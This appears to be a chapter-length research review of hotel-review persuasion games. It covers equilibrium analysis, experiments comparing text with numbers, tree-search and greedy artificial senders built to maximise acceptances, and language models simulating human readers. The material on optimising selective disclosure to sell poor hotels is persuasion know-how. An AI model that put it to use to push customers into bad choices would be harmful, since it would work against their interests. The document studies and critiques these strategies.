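| Score sent | Average scores of the hotels in the group | Group average | Receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.2 | 6.66, 7.97, 8.94, 9.19, 9.54 | 8.46 | Accepts |
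| 9.6 | 7.44, 8.11, 9.77 | 8.44 | Accepts |
| 8.3 | 8.33 | 8.33 | Accepts |
| 6.3 | 4.17 | 4.17 | Declines |

A receiver who knew the hotel was the one averaging 6.66 would decline it. But one of its guests gave it a 9.2, and so did guests of four other hotels. A receiver who sees a 9.2 expects to gain 0.46 points, so he accepts, even though two of those five hotels would lose him points on average.

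She can't sell the tenth hotel this way. The only scores it shares with other hotels are 3.3, 5.8 and 6.3, and even the best group she could form around any of them averages only about 7.1. She therefore sells nine hotels, three more than if the receiver knew every average, and he earns 3.95 points instead of 5.88. As with Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor, the sender gains by mixing good cases with bad ones, and the receiver is right to accept the mix.

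A greedy sender would do worse against a receiver who reasoned this way. If she always sent the highest score, the receiver would know that a 9.2 came from the hotel averaging 6.66 and a 9.6 from the hotel averaging 7.44. The receiver would decline both, and she would sell seven hotels. To sell nine, she has to send a 9.2 or a 9.6 for some of the better hotels instead of their top scores, so that the receiver can't tell them from the poor ones.

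Text makes this easier for her, because few readers could tell a review scored 9.2 from one scored 10. If receivers can only distinguish warm reviews from cool ones, the nine hotels with at least one score above 8 form a single group with an average of 8.44. Apel and colleagues call this looser pattern a *full pooling equilibrium*, in which the sender shows a review scoring above 8 whenever the hotel has one, and the receiver accepts whenever he gets one.

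A credulous receiver would behave the same way, because he believes every warm review. This does him no harm against a pooling sender with these ten hotels, because accepting happens to be the correct response. In the earlier example, where half of the hotels were bad and each bad one lost him 1.5 points, believing every warm review was a mistake. Acceptance of warm reviews in this experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether receivers saw through the sender.

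### Does text bring play closer to equilibrium?

Apel and colleagues repeated the game with numbers in place of text. Sixty senders saw seven scores without reviews and sent one score to a receiver. In two other versions, senders saw both reviews and scores. They sent only a score in one version, and a review with its score in the other.

The two hotels averaging 6.66 and 7.44 are the best test of senders. Both are bad deals, but each has three scores above 8, so a pooling sender would show one of those scores.

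| Sender sees | Receiver sees | Senders showing a score above 8 for these two hotels |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews and scores | Review | About 85% |
| Scores only | Score | Fewer than with text |
| Reviews and scores | Score | About 85% |
| Reviews and scores | Review and score | About 85% |

Receivers also behaved differently in the two versions. Those who read a review accepted more often as its hidden score rose, roughly as the equilibrium predicts. Those who saw only a score accepted hotels too often when it was below 8, and significantly more often than receivers who read reviews with such scores (p = 0.007). Apel and colleagues conclude that both players follow the equilibrium when they communicate in words but not when they use only numbers.

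The third row of the table is a problem for this conclusion as it applies to senders. These senders sent only a number, yet they chose scores above 8 about as often as senders who sent text. Unlike the 60 senders in the second row, they had read the reviews. Apel and colleagues count this as support for the effect of language. But the receiver got no words, so if language made the difference, it did so through what the sender had read. The experiment doesn't show why reading reviews would make senders bolder.

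The evidence is better for receivers. Those who saw only a score accepted too many low-scoring hotels even when the sender had read the reviews. Raifer, Rotman and colleagues (2021) used the data from this version in *Designing an Automatic Agent for Repeated Language based Persuasion Games* and reported 493 games, so the result doesn't rest on 60 pairs alone. Receivers who got both a review and its score accepted less often at low scores than those who got only the score. When the score was between 7 and 8, they also accepted less often than those who got only the text. Apel and colleagues think vague wording may make such a review seem better than it is, and that seeing the score would prevent this.

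The comparison between text and the scores-only version also has a weakness. The statistical test compares the 60 new receivers with the 408 from the main experiment, and Apel and colleagues describe the scores-only study as an addition to that experiment. Receivers were apparently not randomly assigned to text or scores, so differences between the people in the two groups could explain part of the result.

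Even with text, play fell short of full pooling. In equilibrium, receivers accept nine hotels, but in the experiment they accepted 7.18. Every sender should also send a review scoring above 8 for the two poor hotels, but about 15 percent did not. Some of these senders may have run out of time, in which case the program sent the lowest-scoring review. Receivers also accepted many hotels on reviews scoring between 7 and 8, which in equilibrium they would decline. A model without history cannot explain why exaggeration rose and acceptance fell over the ten rounds.

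Raifer and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the original experiment, cite its equilibrium analysis and write that players do not follow the equilibrium in practice. They later had 100 people play against a program that always showed the highest-scoring review. With the hotels in the second set, a receiver who knew this strategy should have accepted nine, because the eight hotels with a top score of 10 average 8.49 and the one with a top score of 9.6 averages 8.04. People accepted 8.03 on average. The data therefore support a modest version of the claim, which is that receivers who read text respond to low-scoring messages more as the equilibrium predicts than receivers who see numbers do, but neither group plays the equilibrium.

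Being closer to equilibrium isn't necessarily good for receivers either. In the full pooling equilibrium, they earn a third less than they would with good information. Apel and colleagues describe text as bringing behaviour closer to "rationality", which for the receiver means buying three hotels he would decline if he knew their scores.

A later experiment gives cleaner evidence that wanting to persuade makes senders more likely to use words instead of numbers. Thaler, Toma and Wang (2025), in *Numbers Tell, Words Sell*, paired 500 senders with 500 receivers. Each sender knew the chance of drawing a red ball from a box and was randomly assigned to earn more for an accurate guess by the receiver, a high guess or a low one. Half of the senders could choose between stating a percentage and using a phrase such as "it is probable". Among them, those paid for accuracy chose words 14 percent of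 the time, and those paid to push the guess up or down did so 25 percentage points more often. In a second study, in which academic researchers reported findings to policymakers, the increase was a similar 29 points.

Senders who preferred words also slanted them more than they slanted their numbers. Thaler and colleagues explain this by plausible deniability. If the true chance is 57 percent, "66 percent" is a lie, but "probable" can pass as true. The other half of the 500 senders in the ball experiment chose between an exact number and a range ten points wide. Those paid to persuade chose the range 30 percentage points more often than those paid for accuracy, which suggests that words appealed to senders in large part because they are imprecise. Receivers corrected too little for the slant even when they knew how the sender was paid.

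This may also explain why senders in the hotel game were as willing to send a flattering score as a flattering review. A guest really did give the hotel a 9.2, so a sender can pass that score on without lying and doesn't need vague wording. Using words instead of numbers should help persuaders more when they make their own claims.

### Which words went with acceptance

Apel and colleagues described each review by 42 yes-or-no features, such as whether it praised the staff, whether it was long, and whether it used strong words. They compared how often receivers accepted after reviews with and without each feature. Booking.com reviews have separate positive and negative parts, and receivers accepted 72 percent more often when the positive part wasn't empty. They accepted 25 percent more often when the review had a positive closing line such as "We would stay there again". They also accepted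 more often after strong praise than after mild praise, and less often after strong complaints than after mild ones.

They also trained a model to predict from these features how often receivers would accept after a given review, and ranked the features by how much they contributed to its predictions. The strongest positive words ranked first, followed by an explicit statement that there was nothing negative to report, then complaints about the room and negative words of medium strength.

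The experiment doesn't show that a sender would persuade more receivers by adding a closing line and a few superlatives. Good hotels have happier guests, and happy guests tend to do several of these things at once. The guest who praised the views from the Barcelona hotel also called the trip perfect, hoped to return and couldn't think of anything negative. A receiver who accepted after reading this review could have been responding to any of those statements, or to the overall impression that the guest loved the hotel.

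The senders' choices make the problem worse. Receivers saw only the reviews that senders picked, and senders could see the scores. If senders tended to pick reviews with strong praise for some hotels and not for others, the comparison also reflects which hotels those were and what else the reviews mentioned. Apel and colleagues warn that their ranking shows correlation and not necessarily causation. A proper test would randomly assign receivers to see the same review with or without its closing line.

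The number of decisions also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. All 4,080 decisions in the main set were responses to at most 70 different reviews, which is very few for separating the effects of 42 features. If a feature appears in only a handful of reviews, its apparent effect may come from something else in one or two of them.

Some of the features are also crude. The list of medium-strength negative words includes "really", so the guest who wrote "I really cannot think of anything" under the negative heading counts as having used one. The unhappy guest who gave the same hotel a 5.8 called its location "awesome", which counts as the strongest kind of praise.

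The range of hotels limits the other results too. The second set adds little evidence about hotels in general, because Apel and colleagues chose its scores to resemble those of the first. In both sets, six hotels were worth accepting and only one was terrible, which made it fairly safe to trust a warm review. The same receivers could have lost far more if there had been more terrible hotels with one delighted guest each. Apel and colleagues also point to earlier research in which people behaved differently in laboratory games than in real social interactions. A traveller spending several hundred dollars would probably look for a second review, which the receivers could not do.

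## Artificial senders that choose which review to show

The first artificial senders in the hotel game chose one of a hotel's seven reviews to show, as the human agents had done. They are now outdated, because language models can write a new pitch for each customer. They are still useful as evidence because researchers tested them on people and found that a one-line rule sold more hotels than a program that planned ahead.

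### How the tree-search sender works

Raifer and colleagues built a sender designed solely to get as many of the ten hotels accepted as possible. Its acceptance model predicts whether the receiver will accept a hotel after reading a given review, and its value model predicts how many acceptances the sender will collect over the rest of the game. The sender uses both models to compare the seven reviews through *Monte Carlo tree search*, a planning method best known from programs that play Go.

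Both models are LSTMs, neural networks that process a sequence in order, so they can take the whole game so far into account. Raifer and colleagues trained them on the 408 games between people in the main set. For each round, the networks receive the 42 features that Apel and colleagues had used to describe a review, plus 20 features of the game. Some of the game features record the receiver's behaviour, such as how often he accepted a hotel and then lost points. Others describe the current offer, including facts only the sender knows, such as whether the review is among the hotel's three best.

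The acceptance model correctly predicted 82.4 percent of people's decisions in the games with the second set of hotels, but always predicting acceptance would probably have been right about 72 percent of the time, since receivers accepted that share of hotels in the training games. The value model was weaker, with a typical error of 1.11 acceptances, slightly worse than the 1.08 from always guessing the training games' average. It did predict the exact number more often than that baseline (38.9 percent of the time versus 33.7 percent).

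Suppose the sender has three more rounds to play after this one, and the new hotel has the scores 4.2, 4.2, 6.3, 6.7, 7.1, 8.3 and 10. The hotel averages 6.69, so the receiver should decline it. The sender would proceed roughly as follows, with predictions invented for the example:

1. It treats the seven reviews as seven possible moves.
2. It tries one out, say the review scored 10. Given this review and the earlier rounds, the acceptance model puts the chance that the receiver accepts at 85 percent.
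3. It simulates his answer and continues into the rounds that follow. The value model supplies a first estimate for any line of play that the program has not yet explored.
4. It repeats this many times and keeps an average for each review. The 10 brings 0.85 acceptances now and 2.1 later, or 2.95 in all. The 8.3 brings only 0.75 now but 2.3 later, because the simulated receiver stays more trusting after a milder review. Its total is 3.05.
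5. After a minute and a half it stops and sends the review with the best total, here the 8.3.

After the real receiver decides, the program adds his decision and the randomly drawn score to the history, then repeats the process for the next hotel.

Seven reviews and two possible answers make 14 branches per round, or 38,416 over four rounds, not counting different hotels and draws. The program can't examine them all, so it spends most of its simulations on reviews that have done well so far and occasionally checks the others. The usual version of the method adds a bonus of *c*√(ln *N*/*n*) to each review's average result, where *N* is the number of simulations so far and *n* is the number that tried this review. Raifer and colleagues set *c* to 0.5, with payoffs rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. After 1,000 simulations, a review tried 10 times gets a bonus of 0.42, and one tried 400 times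 gets 0.07.

### The tournament against simulated receivers

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so Raifer and colleagues first tested the sender on six simulated receivers, with 1,000 games against each. One receiver was the acceptance model. Four were copies of it with the chance of acceptance raised or lowered by 10 or 20 percentage points. The sixth was a separate model that represented the reviews using BERT, an early language model, instead of the 42 features.

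The table gives the average number of hotels accepted out of ten. Under the honest rule, the sender shows the best review of a good hotel and the worst review of a bad one.

| Simulated receiver | Tree search | Greedy rule | Median review | Honest rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sender's own acceptance model | 7.12 | 6.77 | 6.46 | 6.21 |
| Same, 10 points more trusting | 8.10 | 7.94 | 7.24 | 7.24 |
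| Same, 20 points more trusting | 8.77 | 8.82 | 8.02 | 7.99 |
| Same, 10 points more stubborn | 6.04 | 5.55 | 5.45 | 5.14 |
| Same, 20 points more stubborn | 5.02 | 4.46 | 4.66 | 4.08 |
| Separate model using BERT | 7.04 | 7.82 | 6.85 | 6.86 |
| Average | 7.02 | 6.89 | 6.45 | 6.25 |

Tree search sold the most hotels on average, and the honest rule sold fewer than picking reviews at random, which sold 6.53. Planning helped most with stubborn receivers. The most trusting receiver accepted almost anything, so the greedy rule did as well as tree search. With the most stubborn receiver, tree search sold over half a hotel more than the greedy rule, and even showing the median review sold slightly more than showing the best one.

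However, the average overstates how well the tree search performs, because five of the six receivers were versions of the model inside the sender. The sender's predictions about these receivers were either exactly right or wrong by a fixed amount, an advantage that no sender has with people. In those five match-ups, the tree search beat the greedy rule by an average of 0.30 hotels. Against the only receiver that Raifer and colleagues had trained separately, it did worse than the greedy rule by 0.78 hotels.

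Raifer and colleagues also report that the sender showed higher-scoring reviews to more trusting receivers, but the difference was tiny. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score of the reviews it showed rose from 0.483 for the most stubborn receiver to 0.491 for the most trusting.

It is also hard to tell how much the search contributed. A version that used the value model without search sold 6.66 hotels, but it chose reviews at random, with better odds for those with higher predicted payoffs, instead of always choosing the review with the highest. Some of the difference from 7.02 may come from this randomness.

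The choice of topics looks more like salesmanship, because the sender seems to have drawn attention to the location when the hotel itself was poor. For hotels averaging below 7.5, 92.5 percent of the reviews that the sender chose praised the location and 46.8 percent praised the staff. For hotels averaging above 8.5, 81.3 percent praised the staff. However, only two of the ten hotels fall into the low group, with 14 reviews between them, and their unhappy guests may have found little to praise besides the location.

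### The test with people

Raifer and colleagues then recruited 100 people to play against the tree search and another 100 to play against the greedy rule. They used the second set of hotels and the same attention checks as the original experiment.

| | Tree search | Greedy rule |
|---|---|---|
| **All receivers** | 100 people | 100 people |
| Hotels accepted | 7.44 | 8.03 |
| Receiver's points | 1.03 | 2.21 |
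| **Receivers who accepted at most eight** | 70 people | 50 people |
| Hotels accepted | 6.51 | 6.60 |
| Receiver's points | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| **Receivers who accepted nine or ten** | 30 people | 50 people |
| Hotels accepted | 9.61 | 9.46 |
| Receiver's points | 1.80 | 3.70 |

(The figures for receivers who accepted nine or ten hotels follow from the others by subtraction.)

The greedy rule sold 0.59 more hotels per receiver. If acceptances varied between people as much as in the original experiment, chance would typically produce a gap of about 0.2 between two groups of 100, so the difference is probably real. Raifer and colleagues report an average of 7.36 for human senders, apparently with the same hotels. The tree search therefore did about as well as people, and the greedy rule, which ignores the receiver, did better than both.

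Receivers also earned more with the greedy rule, which is more surprising because senders who sold more hotels in the simulations had generally left their receivers with fewer points. One likely reason is that the tree search sold more of the four hotels averaging below 8, on which receivers lost points, while the greedy rule sold more of the six on which they gained points.

With these hotels, the greedy rule also helps receivers identify the worst one. It shows glowing reviews for the other nine, but the worst hotel's best review scores only 6.3. A receiver who accepts every hotel can expect about half a point over the whole game, while one who declines only the hotel with the 6.3 review can expect almost 4 points. The tree search makes the worst hotel harder to identify because it sometimes shows middling reviews of better hotels. In the simulations, the reviews it chose were more varied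 than those human senders chose, and their scores were closer to each hotel's average.

The gap could also be due to luck. A receiver's points depend on one randomly drawn score per hotel, and the total for someone who accepts all ten hotels typically varies by about 4 points from game to game. Between two groups of 100, the draws alone would typically produce a gap of nearly 0.6 points. The actual gap was 1.18 points, about twice as large, and luck would produce a gap of at least that size only about one time in 25.

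Luck seems to have contributed to the scores of the 50 people who accepted nine or ten hotels from the greedy rule. They accepted 9.46 hotels on average, which means 23 people accepted all ten and 27 accepted nine. Even if each of those 27 declined the worst hotel, the group's expected score would be only about 2.4 points per person, but it earned 3.70. Either these people had good draws by chance, or people with good early draws were more inclined to keep accepting.

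Raifer and colleagues attribute the greedy rule's success mostly to the large number of people who accepted nine or ten hotels. The two senders had nearly the same results among receivers who accepted at most eight, whom they describe as having "considered the hotels more carefully". This comparison is weaker than it looks because the number of hotels a person accepts is itself a result of the sender's choices. The greedy rule moved more people out of the group that accepted at most eight, so the 50 who remained may differ from the 70 who remained with the tree search. Accepting nine hotels also doesn't indicate carelessness, since it is the best response to the greedy rule with this set.

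Neither group did well. Receivers paired with the tree search earned 1.03 points, only about half a point more than they could expect from accepting every hotel without reading any reviews. Someone who knew which six hotels to accept would expect 5.6 points.

The simulations ranked the two senders in the wrong order, which may be due to how the tree search uses its predictions. Suppose that all seven reviews are equally persuasive, but the model's prediction for each is off by a random amount, typically 10 percentage points. A sender that picks the review with the highest prediction will tend to pick one the model overrates, by 13 or 14 points on average. This problem did not arise when the sender played against a copy of its own model, because the predictions were correct by construction. It could easily arise with people, especially since the model had learned from only 70 different reviews.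 The greedy rule avoids the problem because it makes no predictions.

### Senders that follow a fixed rule

Shapira and colleagues did not try to build the best possible sender. They wanted a varied collection of simple ones, so that they could study how people respond to different strategies. Each of their senders is a small decision tree. It asks at most two yes-or-no questions in a row and then shows the hotel's best review, its worst, or the one closest to the average score. Four questions are available:

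- Is the current hotel good?
- Did the receiver accept in the previous round?
- Was the previous hotel good?
- Has the receiver earned more points than the number of hotels he has accepted?

There are three possible rules with no questions and 1,179 with up to two questions in a row. Shapira and colleagues used twelve of the 1,179, split them into two sets of six, and had different people play against each set. The resulting 87,204 decisions were later used to train models of how readers decide.

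The greedy rule has no conditions, and the honest rule depends only on whether the hotel is good. The *backward-looking* rule depends only on whether the receiver accepted last time. If he did, the sender shows the best review, exploiting his trust. If he declined, the sender shows the review closest to the average, which should help repair their reputation.

Another of the twelve does the opposite and pushes harder after a refusal. Under a further rule, the sender shows the best review of a good hotel and a mildly unfavourable review of a bad one. This resembles the strategy of the sender with commitment, who recommends every good hotel and some of the bad ones.

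In a later study on whether language models can stand in for human participants, Shapira and colleagues compared the six rules of the first set by how often receivers accepted. The greedy rule won the most acceptances, both from people and from receivers played by five language models of the time. Four of the models responded to the senders much as people did, but Google's Chat-Bison was noticeably easier to manipulate.

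This result is stronger evidence for the greedy rule than the earlier one, because the mix of hotels was less favourable to the rule. About half of the 1,068 hotels in this game were good, so a receiver who accepted everything would earn only about 5 of the 10 possible points. Receivers also had more reason to be suspicious, because the game's app store description warned them that the travel agents "don't always want the best for you" and told them to work out each agent's strategy.

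However, the comparison covers only six rules, and none of them uses the text of the reviews. It shows that the greedy rule beats some plausible alternatives, but not that it is the best of all 1,179 or that a capable planner could not beat it.

### Why greed works, and when reputation should defeat it

Arithmetic partly explains why a greedy sender can outsell an honest one. When half of the hotels are bad, an honest sender whom receivers trust completely sells five out of ten. A greedy sender sells more than that if receivers accept over half of its offers. People in these experiments tend to believe a positive review, so a greedy sender can lose a good deal of trust and still sell more.

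Receivers also find it hard to detect a greedy sender. In Raifer and colleagues' experiment, eight hotels had a top review of 10. Only 18 of these hotels' 56 scores were below 8, so a receiver who accepted all eight would gain points about two times in three. One of the eight averaged 7.74, which made it a bad deal, but four of its seven scores would still leave the receiver ahead. Ten rounds are too few for a receiver to tell whether disappointing scores come from bad luck or a biased sender.

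A short game also gives the sender little reason to protect its reputation. Suppose that showing the best review instead of an average one raises the chance of acceptance by 25 percentage points now and lowers it by *d* points in every later round. In the first of ten rounds, showing the best review raises the expected number of acceptances unless *d* is above 25/9, or about 2.8 points. With two rounds left after the current one, that threshold is 12.5 points. In the last round, showing the best review is always better because there are no later rounds for it to affect.

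A greedy sender should do much worse once receivers understand its strategy and the relationship lasts. In the earlier example with 200 hotels, sophisticated receivers bought nothing from a greedy sender, but bought five sixths of the hotels from one who had committed to a more restrained rule. Suppose receivers accept everything from a greedy sender for the first *k* rounds, then recognize its strategy and never accept again, while they believe the more restrained sender from the start. After *T* rounds, the greedy sender has sold *k* hotels and the restrained one 5*T*/6. The greedy sender therefore sells more only if *T* is below 6*k*/5.

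In a ten-round game, the greedy sender does better if customers need at least nine rounds to recognize its strategy. In Jin and colleagues' experiment on missing information, receivers kept making errors for about thirty rounds even with feedback. If customers learned that slowly, greed would be the better strategy only in relationships shorter than 36 rounds. These figures are a rough guide, because real customers would not change their minds all at once.

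How well a greedy sender does depends on how many rounds its reputation lasts. A program that meets each customer for ten rounds can be greedy with all of them, as long as customers don't share their experiences. If every customer can see how earlier customers fared, the program is in effect playing one very long game, and a bad recommendation can lose it sales to future customers. A greedy strategy should also fail sooner where most products are bad, because receivers then lose more often and have more reason to refuse by default. Consistent with this, the most stubborn simulated receiver bought slightly more hotels from the sender that showed the median review than from the greedy one.

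People learn about these senders slowly. In Shapira and colleagues' app, players had to score 8 to 10 points, depending on the target, in a ten-round game before they could move on to the next sender. The median player who finished needed 37 games to get past all six senders, or about six games per sender. Players' decisions became more accurate as they approached the game in which they reached the target. Some of this improvement would appear even without learning, because the count stops at the first successful game and players can reach a high target partly by luck.

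## Predicting and simulating how readers decide

A sender that adapts its message has to predict what the reader will do after each message it could send, while a greedy sender doesn't need to know anything about the reader. The acceptance model in Raifer and colleagues' tree search made these predictions for seven reviews at a time. With a good enough model, a seller could compare thousands of drafts of a pitch without showing any of them to a customer. If the model also takes into account what each customer has done so far, the seller can send different messages to different customers.

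*Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE* (Arnold, 2026) describes an agent that estimates what type of opponent it is facing and chooses among five kinds of moral appeal for its message. Hayden Arnold entered it in a 2026 competition that used GLEE, a collection of economic games that people and programs play in ordinary language. Across 9,337 messages from live games, the choice of appeal in the persuasion game was strongly correlated with whether the buyer bought, even after controls for product quality, round and game settings. This correlation doesn't prove that the appeals caused the purchases, because the agent favours appeals that have worked before, so willing and unwilling buyers may have received different ones.

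Platforms also want models of readers, for reasons beyond sales. Shapira and colleagues give the example of a booking site that wants to know how satisfied its customers will be and how particular sellers affect customers' welfare. A new seller has no record with customers, but the site could run the seller's strategy against simulated customers and estimate how many bad hotels they would accept. The seller could use the same simulation to find the strategy that sells the most.

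### The phone game

Most of the evidence comes from the 87,204 decisions that Shapira and colleagues recorded in their phone game, Travel or Trouble. They offered it in Apple's and Google's app stores from May 2022 to January 2023. People who downloaded it before December 2022 played with the first six of the twelve automated travel agents, and those who downloaded it later played with the other six.

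| | First six agents | Second six agents |
|---|---|---|
| Players who finished | 210 | 35 |
| Decisions | 71,579 | 15,625 |
| Median games per player | 34.5 | 55 |

The data cover only people who reached the target score of 8 to 10 points against all six of their agents. This probably excludes many of the most credulous readers. Someone who believed every glowing review from the greedy agent would accept nearly every hotel and be right about half the time. They would reach 8 points by luck in about one game in 18, and 9 points in one in 93. Many such players would presumably give up before reaching the target.

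The players were unusual in other ways. At least half were students, who earned half a point on a course grade for finishing, and some of the others had a chance to win $100. These rewards depended on finishing, not on deciding well in any particular round, so players had reason to hurry. In later work with this data, Shapira and colleagues used only each player's first two games against each agent, because players responded noticeably faster after that and seemed to pay less attention.

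### A simulated reader made of simple rules

Shapira and colleagues wanted to predict how people would respond to senders that were not in the model's training data. They trained models on the 210 players who met the first six agents and tested them on the 35 who met the second six. Because 210 people playing against six agents show only a small part of how readers might respond to other strategies, the researchers added simulated readers who played against agents drawn from all 1,179 possible rules.

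In each round, a simulated reader follows one of these rules, at first with equal probability:

- **Trusting:** He accepts if the agent's reviews in the last few rounds gave a fair impression of the hotels. He ignores the current review.
- **Language-based:** He accepts if Text-Bison, a Google language model, rates the current review at 80 or more out of 100. He ignores everything that happened before.
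- **Random:** He decides by the equivalent of a coin toss.

The simulated player also has a chance of simply making the right decision, which stands in for learning. This chance starts at zero and tends to grow each round, but with the settings that worked best, it reaches only about 4 percent after ten rounds. The simulation assumes that people get better as they keep playing, but it does not model how they work out an agent's strategy.

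A reader who follows the language-based rule is close to the non-sophisticated receiver described earlier. A reader who follows the trusting rule is less credulous than its name suggests, because he stops accepting once a review has misled him. Neither reader considers which other reviews the agent could have shown.

Adding simulated readers improved predictions modestly, raising the accuracy of an LSTM, the kind of network that Raifer and colleagues used, from 82.6 to 83.6 percent. Shapira and colleagues also measured accuracy on hard cases, which they identified by training 15 copies of the network from different random starting points and selecting the decisions on which the copies' predictions differed. These made up 15 percent of all decisions, and accuracy on them rose from 53.7 to 60.8 percent. That 7.1-point gain adds about one point to overall accuracy, so the hard cases account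 for nearly all of the improvement.

The larger figure somewhat overstates the gain, because the hard cases were the ones on which the original network was least reliable. On the decisions that were hard for the improved network, the gain was 4.3 points. The test also included only 35 people. Shapira and colleagues report margins of error of about 0.1 points for overall accuracy, but these reflect the randomness of training, not the chance that another 35 people would behave differently. Reassuringly, simulated readers helped every type of model the team tried and improved accuracy on hard cases against each of the six new agents.

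Simulated readers were useful as a supplement to human data but a poor replacement for it. A network trained only on simulated readers predicted readers' decisions correctly 78.6 percent of the time. Adding one simulated reader for each human player improved predictions about 30 percent as much as doubling the number of human players would have.

When Shapira and colleagues removed the assumption that readers improve, the simulated readers no longer improved the predictions. The language-based and trusting rules each produced about 71 percent of the full improvement when used without the other two rules, so they seem to capture some of the same behavior.

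Predictions were only slightly less accurate when the senders were unfamiliar. A network trained on 34 people was right 81.8 percent of the time when those people had met the same agents as the test players, and 80.2 percent when the same number of people had met different agents. This is encouraging for platforms that want to assess a new seller and for sellers who want to try a new strategy. But all twelve agents chose among a hotel's best, worst and average reviews, and a sender that writes its own text could differ from them much more than they differ from one another.

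### Language models as substitute players

Language models can also play the receiver. In *Can LLMs Replace Economic Choice Prediction Labs?*, Shapira and colleagues gave five chat models the instructions from the phone game and had them play against the first six agents. To vary the simulated players, they began each prompt with one of eight instructions, such as to behave like an optimistic person or like someone who cares about the hotel's price. They then trained an LSTM on the simulated decisions and tested it on 100 of the human players.

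For comparison, they simulated players who responded only to the tone of the current review. They also trained the network on data from up to 110 people who were not in the test. Human players accepted about 1.4 hotels for every one they declined, so always predicting acceptance would have been right about 58 percent of the time.

| Data used to train the network | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
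| 4,096 simulated players who respond only to tone | 76.6% |
| 110 people | About 78% |
| 4,096 players simulated by Qwen-2-72B | 79.1% |
| Players simulated by Llama-3-8B after training on 110 people | 80.1% |

Alibaba's Qwen-2-72B was the best of the five models, and about 500 of its players were enough to beat the 110 people. These players were cheaper than people, but each took seven and a half minutes to produce on a machine with eight graphics processors, and the full set took about three weeks.

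Of the five models, only Qwen and Google's Gemini 1.5 produced better training data than the tone-only players did. The other three did worse, including the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, so a large model did not necessarily simulate readers realistically.

The 80.1 percent in the last row came from Llama-3-8B, the weakest of the five models. Shapira and colleagues fine-tuned it (continued its training) on the decisions of the 110 people, then had it simulate new players. Before that, its simulated players had given only about 72 percent accuracy. A modest amount of human data therefore helped more than using a much larger model. This is probably the study's most practical result for a company that already has records of its customers' decisions.

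The networks trained on simulated players produced less reliable probabilities. If a well-calibrated model predicts an 80 percent chance of acceptance for each of 100 decisions, about 80 of them should be acceptances. *Expected calibration error* measures the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. It was 0.15, or 15 percentage points, for the network trained on players simulated by the fine-tuned Llama. Adding the same 110 people's decisions to the simulated ones reduced the error to 0.08 without changing the accuracy.

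Calibration matters to anyone who uses the predictions to make choices. If a model predicts acceptance for two reviews, a seller choosing between them has to rely on the probabilities. A platform estimating how many customers will accept a bad hotel has to add up the probabilities, and an error of 15 points could make a harmful seller look acceptable.

Shapira and colleagues ran a smaller check on GLEE's persuasion games, where language models write the sales messages. A network trained on 1,024 games between language models predicted human buyers better than one trained on 72 games with people, as long as it could see at least the last four rounds. Because the training sets differed in size as well as in who played, the result shows that many cheap simulated games can be more useful than a few expensive human ones, but not that a simulated buyer is as informative as a real one.

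### How much of a decision is in the text?

A fully credulous reader would respond only to the current review, so the tone-only players roughly test how far credulity can explain people's decisions. Always predicting acceptance is 58 percent accurate. The tone-only players raise accuracy to 76.6 percent, and Qwen's players, who can also respond to earlier rounds, raise it to 79.1 percent. Most of what these models can predict comes from the review text, and the course of the game adds a smaller but consistent amount.

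Shapira and colleagues found further evidence that history matters. They compared how often people and each language model accepted after particular outcomes in the previous two rounds, and how often they accepted reviews in particular score ranges. Models that responded to past outcomes more like people produced more useful training data, while models that responded to review scores more like people produced less useful data. The comparison covered only five models, all of which already read reviews competently, so the second result is no reason to think that tone is unimportant.

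They also limited the fine-tuned Llama's memory to one or two rounds. The shorter its memory, the worse its simulated players were as training data. People's decisions apparently depend on more than how the last hotel turned out.

Readers' loss of trust may not explain all of this. A player's earlier decisions also reflect what kind of person he is, so someone who has accepted seven of eight hotels is likely to accept the ninth, even if he has learned nothing about the agent. Earlier rounds also show which agent he is facing, and therefore which reviews he is likely to see next. In the earlier study, the language-based rule ignored history, yet its acceptance rates after different histories had a correlation of 0.70 with people's, compared with 0.67 for the trusting rule, which uses only history.

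Against the honest agent, predictions based on tone alone were better than those based on either human or language-model data. A reader who trusts this agent only has to judge whether the review is positive. Against the other five agents, tone alone did not give the best predictions, as one would expect if readers adjust to senders who mislead them.

Most plausibly, people begin by taking reviews more or less at face value and become warier after bad experiences. Jin and colleagues' receivers also improved through feedback on their own mistakes. A sophisticated reader would discount a glowing review even in the first round, before being misled. The phone game's data include only people who eventually won, so ordinary customers probably become wary more slowly than these figures suggest.

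### Newer models and the effect of alignment

The five models in that study are now well out of date. The closest newer test is *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026), which examines whether the training that makes a model a good assistant also makes it worse at modelling people. It compares *base* models, which have only learned to predict text, with *aligned* versions that developers trained further on examples and human preferences.

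Their data contain 10,050 human decisions in four kinds of game, including 3,180 by buyers in a persuasion game. The buyers played 20 rounds against a language model without knowing it was one. For each decision, the researchers gave a model the game so far and compared the probabilities it assigned to "yes" and "no" as the next word. They measured how well these probabilities matched the human decisions.

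In the persuasion game, 36 of the 120 pairs of models predicted well enough for a fair comparison, and the base model did better in 32 of those 36. In the first round, the aligned models did better in 30 comparisons and the base models in 23. The base models did better overall only from the second round onwards. The researchers suggest that alignment favours behaviour that people approve of, which is a reasonable guide to a buyer's first decision but a worse one once the buyer has started to retaliate against a seller who misled him.

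This suggests that the earlier study may have understated how well language models can simulate readers, because all five of its models were chat versions. It also suggests that more capable models won't necessarily be more realistic. In the three other kinds of game, the base models' advantage grew with model size. The researchers could only test models with downloadable weights, since companies rarely release the base versions of their strongest models. They also varied the wording of the prompts as a check, but this produced no usable comparisons for the persuasion game.

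### Readers built from equations

An instruction such as "behave like an optimistic person" leaves the model to decide what an optimist would believe. Cheng and colleagues give it an equation instead. One option is the full version of Grether's model, which also adjusts the weight of the reader's earlier belief:

odds after the evidence = (odds before)^α × (strength of the evidence)^β

Bayes' rule is the case where both powers are 1, and an α below 1 describes a reader who gives too little weight to his prior belief. Another model is a cautious reader, who moves only part of the way from his prior belief to the one Bayes' rule gives.

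Suppose a reader starts at 50 percent and receives evidence that is three times as likely if a claim is true as if it is false. A Bayesian reader moves to 75 percent. A reader with β = 2 moves to 90 percent, because the odds become nine to one instead of three to one. A cautious reader who moves half as far as the Bayesian reaches 62.5 percent.

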